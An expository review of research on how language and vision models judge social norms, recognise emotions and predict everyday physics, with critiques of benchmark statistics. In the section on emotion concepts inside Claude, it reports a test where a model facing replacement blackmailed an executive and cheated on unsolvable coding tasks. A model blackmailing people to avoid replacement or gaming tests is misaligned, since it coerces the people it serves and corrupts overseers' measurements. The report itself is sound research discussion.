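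### Who reacts when someone breaks a norm

Suppose a man on a train puts his bare feet on the seat opposite. Most passengers will disapprove, but most will probably say nothing. A sister travelling with him might tell him to take his feet down. Expectations about who reacts to a broken norm, and how, are called metanorms. Knowing that the act is rude isn't enough to predict these reactions.

Models do well at judging how one person treats another in the simplest cases. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested 21 models on 43,200 prompts in which one person either helped another or refused. If the other person had a good reputation, every model except the old Llama 2 7B approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. These judgments match the norms that theorists have identified as best at sustaining cooperation.

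*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested metanorms more fully with NormReact, a dataset of 450 short descriptions of someone breaking a norm, based on situations from Reddit. In one, a man wears his friend's and brother's underwear. 871 raters in the United States each read three scenarios and predicted what the violator would feel, what observers would feel and do, and what observers *should* do. They considered family and close friends as observers, then coworkers and acquaintances, then strangers. The possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority, staying away and offering praise.

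People expected reactions to depend strongly on closeness:

| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the person |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The raters also expected more anger, contempt and disgust from strangers than from family (65% of the emotions they chose for strangers, against 47% for family). They therefore expected strangers to disapprove the most but be the least likely to act on it. Rai and colleagues' explanation is that a stranger usually has no recognised right to correct someone, and that trying to may itself be rude.

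They put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). Overall, the models predicted more punishment than people did, and the open models in particular predicted far too much gossip among acquaintances. When asked what observers ought to do, the models tended to switch from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models also left out most of the shame and guilt that people thought a violator's own family would feel. This makes observers seem purely hostile, even though an embarrassed brother might apologise and return the underwear himself.

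### How far to trust the comparison

The 60% figure for strangers averages roughly 2,600 responses, so it is a fairly reliable summary of what these raters expected, but the answer for any one scenario is much less reliable. Rai and colleagues report at least three raters per scenario, and the 450 scenarios averaged fewer than six responses each. Agreement between raters was only moderate. If 60% of all Americans would predict that a stranger does nothing, a majority of three randomly chosen raters would still predict a sanction about 35% of the time. In those cases, a model that gave the more common view would be marked wrong.

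This weakens scores that depend on individual scenarios. The researchers scored predictions of sanctions with F1, which combines the share of predicted sanctions that were right (precision) and the share of actual sanctions that the model caught (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The models' average F1 fell from 0.80 for close ties to 0.48 for strangers, which the paper takes as a sign that models handle strangers badly. (Elsewhere it gives 0.69 for close ties on the same test.) But F1 also falls when sanctions become rarer. A model that predicted a sanction every time would get about 0.88 if 78% of the right answers were sanctions, and about 0.57 if only 40% were. Much of the decline could therefore come from a change in how common sanctions are.

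The way models answer may also distort the comparison of percentages. Suppose that, in every scenario, 40% of people expect an acquaintance to gossip and 38% expect inaction. A model that always named the most commonly expected reaction would be right about which one that was, but it would predict gossip 100% of the time, which could inflate the result on gossip. This can't explain why models overpredict punishment by strangers, because people most often expect strangers to do nothing, and a model that always gave that answer would underpredict punishment.

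The models differed even on strangers, though. The three closed models and GPT-OSS-20B did shift towards inaction when the observer was a stranger. Llama 4 Scout predicted 96% of the reactions that people expected from strangers, but also many that people didn't expect. Claude Opus 4.5 missed over a quarter of the expected reactions. "Too punitive" therefore describes the average model in this study fairly well, but not Claude.

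Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how much others punish, so real strangers may be even more passive than the raters expected. They suggest that online text contains too much outrage, or that post-training rewards firm condemnation, but their data can't separate these causes. They also used only one prompt. A useful next test would be to ask a model, as Dillion and colleagues did, what *share* of strangers would do nothing, and compare its answer with the answers of several dozen raters per scenario.

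### From knowing a norm to following it

All of these studies ask models to describe norms. Häggström warns against treating a model's descriptions as evidence that it will follow the norms, since people often know a norm and break it anyway. Testing whether a model follows a norm requires putting it in a situation where the norm applies to it.

*SCENE* (2026) placed models in group chats where the other members were scripted characters that followed a local norm and reacted when the model broke it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm fewer times after their first breach when they had seen more examples of it beforehand. Four open models showed no such effect. Across models, the model corrected itself after 80.4% of direct complaints but only 61.4% of mocking imitations, perhaps because models often missed that the joke was about them.

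The models' usual manner also interfered with following a group's norms. They complied 99.3% of the time when the norm was to address each other informally, but less often when it was to do so formally. They could presumably have explained either norm if asked.

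## Can models recognise emotions in words, faces and scenes?

People can often recognise shame whether someone writes about it, blushes, or leaves a party early. Models do well when the emotion is described in writing, but much worse with faces and moving scenes. They may miss the visible signs or lose track of how those signs change, or they may understand the emotions less well than the written tests suggest.

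### Emotions in writing

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence partly with multiple-choice tests. In one question, a colleague steals Michael's idea and is praised for it. Michael could argue with the colleague, talk to his boss or quietly resent it, and the answer scored as correct is to talk to his boss. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4, o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as hard for people as the originals.

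The human average came from the studies that first validated the tests, so people and models didn't take them under the same conditions. Still, the gap is large, and it shows that these models could pick out the reaction that the tests' designers thought best. But each question gives only the facts that matter and includes a good response among the options. The tests don't measure whether a model can notice that something is wrong or think of something to say, as a friend hearing about Michael's day over dinner would have to.

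Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, in a Northwestern University study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used 200 real conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Experts, lay raters and three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the supportive replies on features from four ways of assessing empathy. The models were more reliable than the lay raters and nearly matched the level of agreement among experts. The experts agreed less on vague or subjective features.

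The models in this study judged replies to people who had already said that they had a problem, but many people don't say so. A 2026 analysis of 351,734 relationship stories reported that recognition was poor when distress was understated. Someone who writes "He forgot again, but it's fine, I had plenty of ironing to do" may be more unhappy than someone who writes that she is furious. With no word like "furious" to rely on, a reader has to work out what the evening was like. People miss understatement too, so the size of any gap between models and people depends on how well human readers do with the same stories.

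### Emotion concepts inside Claude

A model could choose good answers without using anything like a concept of anger or fear. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests this with the model's internal representations. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. The pattern for fear, for example, was roughly

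v(fear) = average activity in stories about fear − average activity in stories about all the emotions.

Related emotions had similar patterns. The patterns differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant and how calm or excited the emotions were, which are also the main dimensions in people's ratings of emotions. The patterns also responded to new text. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the fear pattern became stronger and the calm pattern weaker.

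The researchers then changed the patterns artificially and observed what the model did. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that a company executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of the runs. Blackmail became more common when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation and less common when they strengthened the one for calm. The same changes affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Strengthening the desperation pattern made it cheat more, sometimes without any emotional language in what it wrote.

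This is better evidence of a concept than a test score or a similarity map, because the pattern affects what the model does, roughly as desperation affects people. But a pattern forced to unusual strength can have effects that it doesn't have in ordinary use.

The experiments don't show that Claude feels desperate, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including those of characters in a story. A novelist likewise needs the concept of desperation to work out what a desperate character would do, and can do this without feeling desperate.

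### Faces in motion

Hallmen and colleagues used still portraits, but an expression may last only a fraction of a second. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (April 2026), Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues proposed that models have difficulty with video because they favour common emotions over rare ones and make poor use of the order and timing of frames.

One test used two collections of video clips: DFEW, which covers seven emotions, and MAFW, which covers eleven, including contempt, helplessness and disappointment. It included equal numbers of clips for each emotion, so a model couldn't score well by naming the common ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right emotion in 63% of the DFEW clips and 39% of the MAFW clips, compared with 14% and 9% for guessing.

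Gemini recognised happiness much better (F1 of 0.60) than disappointment (0.26). For Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open model, the scores were 0.54 and 0.07. Across all eleven emotions, both models' scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with how often each emotion's name appears in English books. Agarwal and colleagues used the books as a stand-in for the models' training data, which they couldn't examine.

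Eleven emotions is a small sample for a correlation, and there is another explanation. A happy face is easy to recognise, while disappointment may look much like sadness to anyone. Agarwal and colleagues reply that models often called disappointment sadness but rarely called sadness disappointment. If the two faces simply looked alike, they argue, models should confuse them in both directions. This suggests that models prefer the more common word. But a person who can't tell two expressions apart may also reasonably choose the more common one, so the one-way errors don't rule out a difficulty in seeing the difference.

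More direct evidence came from training Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 clips, with equal numbers for each emotion, which improved its recognition of the rare emotions. The researchers conclude that the fault was in the data rather than in the model's capacity. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to use the rare labels more often, which is bound to help on a test where every label is equally common. But a model that couldn't distinguish disappointment from other emotions couldn't have gained much from using the word more.

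### Does the order of the frames matter?

To test whether models use the order of events, Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the frames of each clip. They compared the vision-language models with HiCMAE and MAE-DFER, two programs that only classify expressions, which they had trained on the same kind of clips. The scores are F1, averaged over the emotions.

| Model | DFEW, in order | DFEW, shuffled | MAFW, in order | MAFW, shuffled |
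|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCMAE | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| MAE-DFER | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| EmotionQwen | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of the specialised programs by about 15% but barely affected those of the vision-language models. The vision-language models therefore seem to treat a clip as separate pictures in no particular order. That would be a serious fault when judging, for example, whether a smile is fading or growing.

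The table is less clear about whether this fault explains their low scores. Without any training on these clips, Gemini outperformed both specialised programs on DFEW and one of them on MAFW. This conflicts with the paper's general claim that vision-language models struggle to outperform such programs. Gemini matched them on DFEW even with its frames shuffled, so a system can reach their level without using frame order. Shuffling may also have hurt the specialised programs partly because they had trained only on clips in the normal order.

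The number of frames matters too. Brief involuntary expressions last between a quarter and half a second. A model that sees one frame per second will catch such an expression with a probability of

duration of the expression / time between frames = 0.25 to 0.5,

so it will miss at least half of them. At five frames per second, the gap between frames is 0.2 seconds and none can slip through. Qwen2.5-VL and EmotionQwen did improve between one and five frames per second. But with more frames their scores fell, eventually below where they had started. Missing frames can't explain that decline, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to the quantity of nearly identical images, which makes the few informative ones harder to use.

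To fix this, they had the model describe the frames between the main ones, then gave it the main frames together with the descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 0.46 to 0.48 on DFEW and from 0.24 to 0.27 on MAFW. The gains are small, and they don't show that the model had been missing brief expressions, because describing any face in words before naming the emotion might help as much. The study's main comparisons also lack a human baseline, which matters a great deal for emotions such as helplessness that people may rarely recognise from a silent face.

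### When people disagree about a face

*Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing human data. The dataset contains 2,111 videos of 203 people acting out 40 emojis, with their movements transferred to synthetic faces to protect their privacy. Another 1,242 people rated the videos, about 30 per video. The raters chose from up to six words that people had used to describe the emoji, or answered "None". They agreed only weakly, at 0.305 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

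Azari and colleagues tested the largest models in July and August 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the word with the highest average human rating for 43.5% of the videos, and GPT-5.6-Terra, a 2026 model, did so for 42.7%. Four open models scored between 21% and 33%. A single human rater wouldn't always pick the top word either, and the paper doesn't report how often one did, so these scores may be less poor than they look. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6-Terra with its reasoning turned off and gave it 32 still frames from each video.

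Much of the difficulty came from ambiguous faces. Gemini rated the right word highest 60% of the time on the 300 videos that divided people least, and 27% of the time on the 300 that divided them most. When the researchers ran Gemini 25 times on each ambiguous video and averaged its ratings, the figure rose to 39%. As with the portraits, a single written answer left out some of what the model had detected. Averaging also breaks ties, which must have been common because the models had to rate each word from 0 to 3.

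Open models also often answered "None" for faces in which most people saw an expression, an error that ambiguity doesn't explain. InternVL3-8B did so in 60% of such cases, GPT-5.6-Terra in 18% and Gemini in 3%. One typical explanation was that the face looked neutral. A model that detects no expression in such a face fails before the meaning of words like "annoyed" or "desperate" matters.

Azari and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the variety of human answers. They told each model to answer as 25 different people, who ranged from very unfriendly to very friendly and from submissive to dominant. A human rater counted as covered if at least one of the model's 25 answers was close to that rater's. On the ambiguous videos, using these personas raised Gemini's coverage from 25% to 63% and GPT-5.6-Terra's from 28% to 56%. Qwen2.5-Omni, a much smaller model, reached 76% just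 by answering repeatedly with some randomness. An inconsistent model may cover many opinions by accident, so high coverage doesn't show that a model captures the reasons people differ. Nearly all the raters were students at one university, and people of other ages or cultures might disagree in other ways.

The videos show people imitating emojis, and their faces may look different when they are actually annoyed. Azari and colleagues avoid the term "emotion recognition" partly for this reason.

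### Three seconds of other people

In daily life, people seldom judge a face on its own. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2025) compares deep learning models with humans using 250 three-second clips of people doing things together or side by side. At least ten people rated each clip on features such as how close the people in it stand, whether they are communicating, and how pleasant and intense the scene is.

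For each of 348 image models and 8 video models, the researchers fitted a linear formula on 200 of the clips to predict the human ratings from the model's internal representations, then tested it on the other 50. They did the same with more than 20 language models, using sentences people had written about the clips. Image models predicted spatial features best, such as how far apart people stood. For every rating of actions, social contact or feeling, a language model gave the best predictions, though most language models still fell short of the level at which people agreed with each other.

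The language models had an important advantage because they worked from captions written by people who had watched the clips. The instructions asked for a sentence about "actions and interactions", so a caption would often state that two people were talking. Shuffling the words of the captions made no significant difference for most ratings. This suggests that the language models succeeded largely because the captions contained the right words, so their success is weak evidence that they understood the scenes. The result shows that the vision models fell short mainly in getting from moving images to a description such as "talking".

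Language models were poor at predicting activity in the brain areas that respond to moving social scenes, and video models did better. So people probably don't put these clips into words before judging them, even if that is the easiest way for a machine to do it.

The researcher Leyla Isik says in the university's press release, reproduced in SciTechDaily's *AI Fails the Social Test* (2025), that AI systems can't currently recognise what people are doing. The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim. None of the vision models was a chatbot that could answer questions about a clip, and the language models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-2 and BERT. A formula fitted to 200 clips may also miss information that a model has.

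Later work suggests that the vision models lacked three-dimensional information about where people are and which way they face. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) compared over 350 vision models with the 3D positions of people's joints. The joint positions predicted human social judgments better than most of the models did. Each person's position and facing direction alone worked as well as the full set of joints, but only in three dimensions. Whether two people are talking depends heavily on whether they face each other, and a flat image can make strangers at different distances look as if they are together.

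The advantage of captions may also be smaller than the Johns Hopkins averages suggest. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), people judged how alike social videos were by picking the odd one out. The best caption-based model predicted 70.4% of their choices, and the best video model without special training predicted 68.5%. Other video models predicted only around 58 to 64%.

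### Judging an event from the people watching it

A face can also carry information about something out of view. Parreira, Quan and colleagues at Cornell University (2026), in *Bad Idea or Good Prediction?*, tested whether models could use this information. In the experiment, as described in Rambler's Russian news report *Исследование показало слабое место современных моделей ИИ*, models watched short clips of risky moments, such as a toddler carrying an overfull mug of coffee, and predicted whether things would end well. The best open model was right 70% of the time, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right about 63% of the time, roughly the same as people.

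When the models saw only the faces of people watching those scenes, accuracy fell to between 44.5% and 53.8%, about what guessing between the two possible outcomes would give. Some models gave the same answer for every video.

Rambler also reports that people do this much better, but it gives no figure, and the advantage may be modest. If the faces were filmed before the outcome, they could show only what the watchers expected. People who watched the scenes themselves were right only about 63% of the time, so in that case even a perfect reader of one watcher's face would do little better.

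Faces do contain usable information about events, at least for a program trained on them. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded bystanders' facial movements with a camera worn around the neck and trained a program to detect from them when a robot had made a mistake. The program outperformed standard methods and worked especially well on people whose reactions it had already learned. Part of the skill may therefore be knowing how a particular person reacts, which no model in the Cornell test could have learned.

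### Perception, timing or the concept?

The clearest comparison of people and recent models on the same videos concerns intentions, not emotions. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026) used 100 recordings from a robot holding a tray. In 25 of them, the person was about to take something from the tray or put something on it. Five people who watched the videos predicted this with an average F1 of 0.77. The best model result was 0.57, from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. People averaged the same score when they saw only a moving stick figure over a still background.

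Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got its 0.57 from a single cropped picture of the person. With the video, it dropped to between 0.47 and 0.52. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.43 when it had the video and the person's position in it. A model that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.40,

so Gemini was hardly better than that. Its explanations, like those of other models, often reduced the question to whether the person was coming closer. People also noticed where someone was looking and whether their hands were full. Low resolution may explain some of the loss, because the videos were much less sharp than the cropped pictures. But Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also did worse with both together than with the picture alone.

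Timing can't be the whole problem here, since the model did best without any movement to follow. Extra frames weren't harmful in themselves either, because raising the rate from two to eight frames per second improved the scores of both models the researchers tried. The number of frames that Agarwal and colleagues found harmful probably depends on the model and the task.

Part of the problem is basic perception. In *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, vision-language models as a group spread their answers almost evenly over the options when asked where a person was looking, while people were consistently right. The larger and newer models in the study were hardly more accurate. A model that can't follow someone's gaze will miss much of the evidence for whether they fear a dog or the man holding its lead, however well it understands fear. But the best performers included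 GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have long since been replaced, so the test needs to be repeated on current models.

Context can help when a facial expression is misleading. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, had observers describe the emotions of people building a bird feeder with a robot's help. Programs that classify faces tend to mistake a frown of concentration for anger. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gave descriptions closer in meaning to the observers' than the output of such a program, which named an emotion and the objects in view. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose one emotion from a list of seven, its lead over the program in identifying the emotion was too small to be reliable. The list didn't include "focused", an answer the observers often gave.

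Gemini's descriptions were also more positive than the observers', while the face classifier's were more negative, and Gemini's gap was the larger of the two. Hong and colleagues count the positive tone in Gemini's favour, but a robot that labels everyone as content will fail to recognise when someone is unhappy.

The strongest models probably have concepts of common emotions, given the written tests and the patterns inside Claude. The evidence is weaker for rare or understated emotions, because text gives a model fewer clear examples of them. Comparing different models on different tests can't show how much of the gap with video comes from perception. Researchers could instead use Anthropic's method to find the pattern for disappointment in an open vision-language model, then show the model a clip of a disappointed person and, separately, a careful description of the clip. If the pattern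 appeared only with the description, the failure would lie in perception or timing. If it appeared with both and the model still answered "sadness", the failure would lie between detecting the disappointment and answering.

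## Do vision models grasp everyday physics?

Intuitive physics is the untaught understanding of how objects stand, fall, collide and stay hidden. The puppet-show experiments suggest that babies have some of it. Whether a tower of blocks will fall has a definite answer, while people can disagree about whether a face shows disappointment. Researchers can build or simulate the tower to get the right answer, which makes it easier to find out why a model got it wrong.

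Most tests use three kinds of scene: a block tower that may or may not fall, a ball that rolls behind a screen, and a collision in which one ball knocks another off course. The ball behind the screen still exists and should come out on the other side.

The top block of a tower will fall if its middle lies beyond the edge of the block below. A model that predicts such a tower will stand may not have detected how far the block sticks out. It may have detected this but failed to predict that the block would tip. Or the network may contain the right prediction but fail to express it in its answer. Better vision would fix only the first problem, and asking the question in a better way would fix only the third.

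### Seeing the scene

Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, showed five models photographs of real wooden towers. They first asked easy questions to check whether the models could process the images. The models almost always named the background colour, but only OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did well at listing the blocks' colours from top to bottom. When asked whether the tower was stable, GPT-4V did slightly better than guessing. Claude 3 Opus's lead over guessing was too small to be reliable, and the others did no better. People were right only 65.6% of the time, so a perfect score would be the wrong standard for a humanlike grasp of towers.

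GPT-4V named the colours correctly, but it may still have missed the small offsets between blocks that stability depends on. The collision test was even harder to interpret. Models saw a drawing of two balls, with arrows for their paths, and rated from 0 to 100 whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A hadn't been there. GPT-4V answered 100 every time, so it may have predicted badly or just used the scale badly. Most of the models also had trouble saying which way the balls were moving, although the prompt explained the arrows.

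*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models see simple shapes, using tasks that require almost no knowledge of the world. For example, models had to say whether two circles overlap, count the rings in a logo like the Olympic one, and identify which letter of a word has a red oval around it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58% on seven such tasks, where guessing would score 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but didn't test any. Most models did better when the shapes were farther apart, and some came close to 100%.

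One of the experiments suggests that the models capture the shapes but fail to use that information, although the title calls them blind. The researchers trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict the answer from the numbers inside a network. In two small open models, probes on the vision encoder's output could tell whether circles overlapped, and count where lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy. The failure therefore came later, when the language model had to turn the encoder's output into an answer. The commercial models may fail for the same reason, but the researchers couldn't probe them.

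Newer models still make such errors, though how often depends on the pictures. The survey *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026) found that all six frontier models it evaluated did well at recognising objects, counting them and reading text. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) found much worse counting. It tested eight models three times each before GPT-6 Astra was added, and 61.8% of the counting items were not solved by any model in any run. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 questions that involved scanning a whole picture or tracing something through it, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. All three results could be correct if models count well in ordinary pictures and badly in crowded or tangled ones.

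### Separating seeing from predicting

*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on simulations in which scanned household objects fall and collide inside three-dimensional reconstructions of real places. The simulator recorded every object's mass, speed and collisions, so a program could generate 141,000 questions with known answers. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers tested 56 models, but gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 only 15,000 of the questions to save money. These two did best, with the open model InternVL2.5-78B close behind, but most of the others scored between 25% and 35%. The study had no human baseline.

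Questions about objects that had gone out of view were especially difficult. The largest open models from each family averaged 27% on them, hardly better than guessing, and the best-ranked models averaged around 45%.

To test whether models used the picture, Cavada and colleagues covered the object in each question. A model that relies on the image should estimate an object's mass less accurately when the object is hidden, but 12 of 31 models did better. They could answer partly from the words, since anyone can guess roughly what a board game weighs without seeing it. The scores were already close to chance and had little room to fall, so this doesn't prove that the 12 ignored the pictures completely. Still, this test isolates a failure of vision, or at least a failure to use the information the encoder extracts, better than any other part of the study.

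Many of the questions also require more than everyday physics. The models identified materials correctly 42.6% of the time but scored only 24 to 34% on properties such as density and stiffness. A child may know that a cushion is softer than a brick without being able to state the stiffness of either. Cavada and colleagues therefore reworded some questions for five kinds of reader, from a ten-year-old to a physicist. Models generally did best with the wording for undergraduates rather than the wording for children, so the original phrasing had hidden some of their ability.

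Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVista*, tested perception, prediction and judgments of plausibility separately, using real and computer-generated videos. For prediction, a model sees the start of a video and chooses what happens next. For plausibility, it rates how physically realistic a video is, or compares two. The study covered 16 models, and these are the percentages for two recent ones and their predecessors:

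| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 85.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| Putting shuffled frames in order | 41.3 | 82.7 | 52.0 | 90.7 |
| Predicting what happens next | 48.1 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 58.5 |
| Predicting what would happen if a condition changed | 33.6 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 49.6 |
| Choosing the more plausible of two videos | 51.0 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 57.0 |

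GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are far better at ordering frames than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. But GPT-6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.2 at predicting what would happen next (63 right out of 135, compared with 65). Opus 5.5 got 79 right, compared with 65 for Opus 4.6, but with so few questions, that gain could partly be luck.

All four models handled spatial relations well, so much of their difficulty seems to lie in prediction, although PhysVista doesn't fully isolate prediction from other skills. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the relative size of objects correctly only 35% of the time, and misjudging sizes may lead a model to mispredict a collision. Some answer options also differ only in detail, such as whether an object stops just before a certain point or exactly at it. People might get these questions wrong too, but Peng and colleagues report neither a human score nor a chance level.

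Some of the plausibility results look more like failures to express a judgment than failures to understand physics. Kimi K2.5 gave a large share of videos the highest rating, while Grok 4 tended towards the lowest. A model that favors one end of the scale could notice an impossible event and still give its usual rating. Models also tended to choose between two real, physically sound videos instead of calling them equal.

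*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) isolates prediction better because one version of the test has no picture. Each scene has people among ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. Someone pushes a ball, which sets off three to five of these mechanisms in turn. In the version with pictures, the model must predict from one still image who will die. The scenes come in pairs that differ in a single quantity, which decides whether one person lives.

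In one pair of scenes, a small ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw with spikes above a person. If the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the ball tips the seesaw and the spikes hit the person. If it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move. Claude Opus 5.5 got both scenes wrong. A model that gives the same answer for both scenes is right about the person exactly once, so the chance level is 50%.

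Ferrara tested 30 models. The table gives the results of five of them on all 854 scenes. For the middle column, the prompt included the calculation that decides the outcome and the numbers it requires, but not the result.

| Model | Right about the deciding person, no help | Right with the calculation | Both scenes of a pair fully right, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% |
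| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 51% | 76% | 1% |

Difficulty seeing the scenes explains little of this, at least for Claude. On a smaller set of 124 scenes, Ferrara gave three Claude models the exact position of every object in words instead of a picture. Without help, they scored 60 to 64%, compared with 57 to 59% from pictures. Telling them which step to check raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 58% to 73% but made little difference to the other two. Expressing the answer wasn't the main problem either, since all three usually got it right once they had the calculation.

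But the calculation came with speeds and other numbers that nobody could read from a still image. A model might have known what to calculate but estimated one of these numbers badly. The test may also demand more precision than intuitive physics provides. A person glancing at the two seesaws might not notice the difference, and Ferrara didn't test people.

Four Claude models were right 85 to 90% of the time about people whose fate was the same in both scenes, which suggests that they could roughly follow what happened. But in about half of the pairs, none of these people die, so a model that always predicted survival would also do fairly well. The models were overconfident about the person whose fate did change. In most scenes, they put that person's chance of death at either 80% or more or 20% or less, but these predictions were right only 59 to 63% of the time.

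### Answering without words

Programs that generate video don't need to put their predictions into words. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, gave such programs the start of a clip and compared their continuation with the correct one. Each clip concerned one principle, such as support or the persistence of hidden objects. For every object, the researchers computed

overlap score = (area shared by the generated and the correct object) / (area covered by either).

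NVIDIA's Cosmos models averaged between 0.26 and 0.45 on simulated clips. The scoring is strict, since a square that is half its width away from the right place gets only 0.33. Still, the scores correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings of motion quality, so they reflect errors that people notice. The models often drew a convincing curve for a falling ball but got the ball's acceleration wrong.

On tests with hidden objects, the best score was 0.74 for objects that passed behind columns but only 0.21 for two bouncing balls. A model that doesn't grasp that hidden objects persist should do badly on both, though the stationary columns may have raised the first score. None of these errors can come from language, but a model could still fail to draw something it had worked out correctly.

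Other tests use the method of the puppet shows for babies and check whether a program can distinguish a possible event from an impossible one. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) used IntPhys, a collection of video clips that matches possible events with impossible ones. In an impossible clip, an object might disappear behind a screen and reappear somewhere else, or two solid objects might pass through each other. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) points out that an object can obey gravity and still vanish behind a screen, so a program has to combine several abilities to do well.

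*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that V-JEPA, a network trained on video, has reached 98% on tests of this type. Most vision-language models did much worse on hidden objects in NewtPhys, although the tasks are very different.

### The same score, different mistakes

In September 2026, Li and colleagues asked whether a network that scores as well as people also makes the same mistakes. They used Physion, a set of simulated videos in which people or programs see about 1.5 seconds and predict whether two objects will touch. They tested V-JEPA2 (the successor to V-JEPA), VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2, none of which is a vision-language model. They left each network unchanged and trained a small add-on on about 8,000 clips to read the answer from it. They trained eight add-ons per network and took the majority answer. About 100 people had judged each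 of the 1,200 test clips.

V-JEPA2 was right 73.2% of the time and people were right 74.2% of the time, but the model's majority answer differed from people's on 26.4% of the clips. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the halves' majority answers differed on only 4.8% of the clips.

Two individuals would disagree much more often than these halves of about fifty people each. A different comparison is also useful. If V-JEPA2 and people had made their mistakes independently, they would have disagreed on roughly

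0.732 × 0.258 + 0.268 × 0.742 ≈ 0.39,

or 39% of the clips. If their mistakes had coincided as far as possible, they would have disagreed on about 1%. The actual figure of 26.4% lies between these, so V-JEPA2 shared some of people's mistakes but also made many of its own. The mistakes depended on the type of scene:

| Scene | V-JEPA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.5% |
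| Collisions | 83.8% | 80.3% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the networks do well when shapes and positions are enough to find the answer, while people do better when they have to imagine a chain of events. The results for linked objects don't fit this pattern neatly. DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, scored only 60.7% on them, which the researchers attribute to the importance of movement over time. They also warn that some of the rolling scenes depend on how the simulator drew them.

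To infer strategies, they described each clip with 37 physical measurements. Some concern the scene itself, such as mass and friction, and others the movement before the video stops. The rest concern what happens afterwards, which neither people nor networks could see. The researchers then fitted a linear formula that used these measurements to predict which clips people got right, and did the same for each network. The weights in a formula form a kind of fingerprint, because they record what makes a clip easy or hard. For two fingerprints a and b,

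similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

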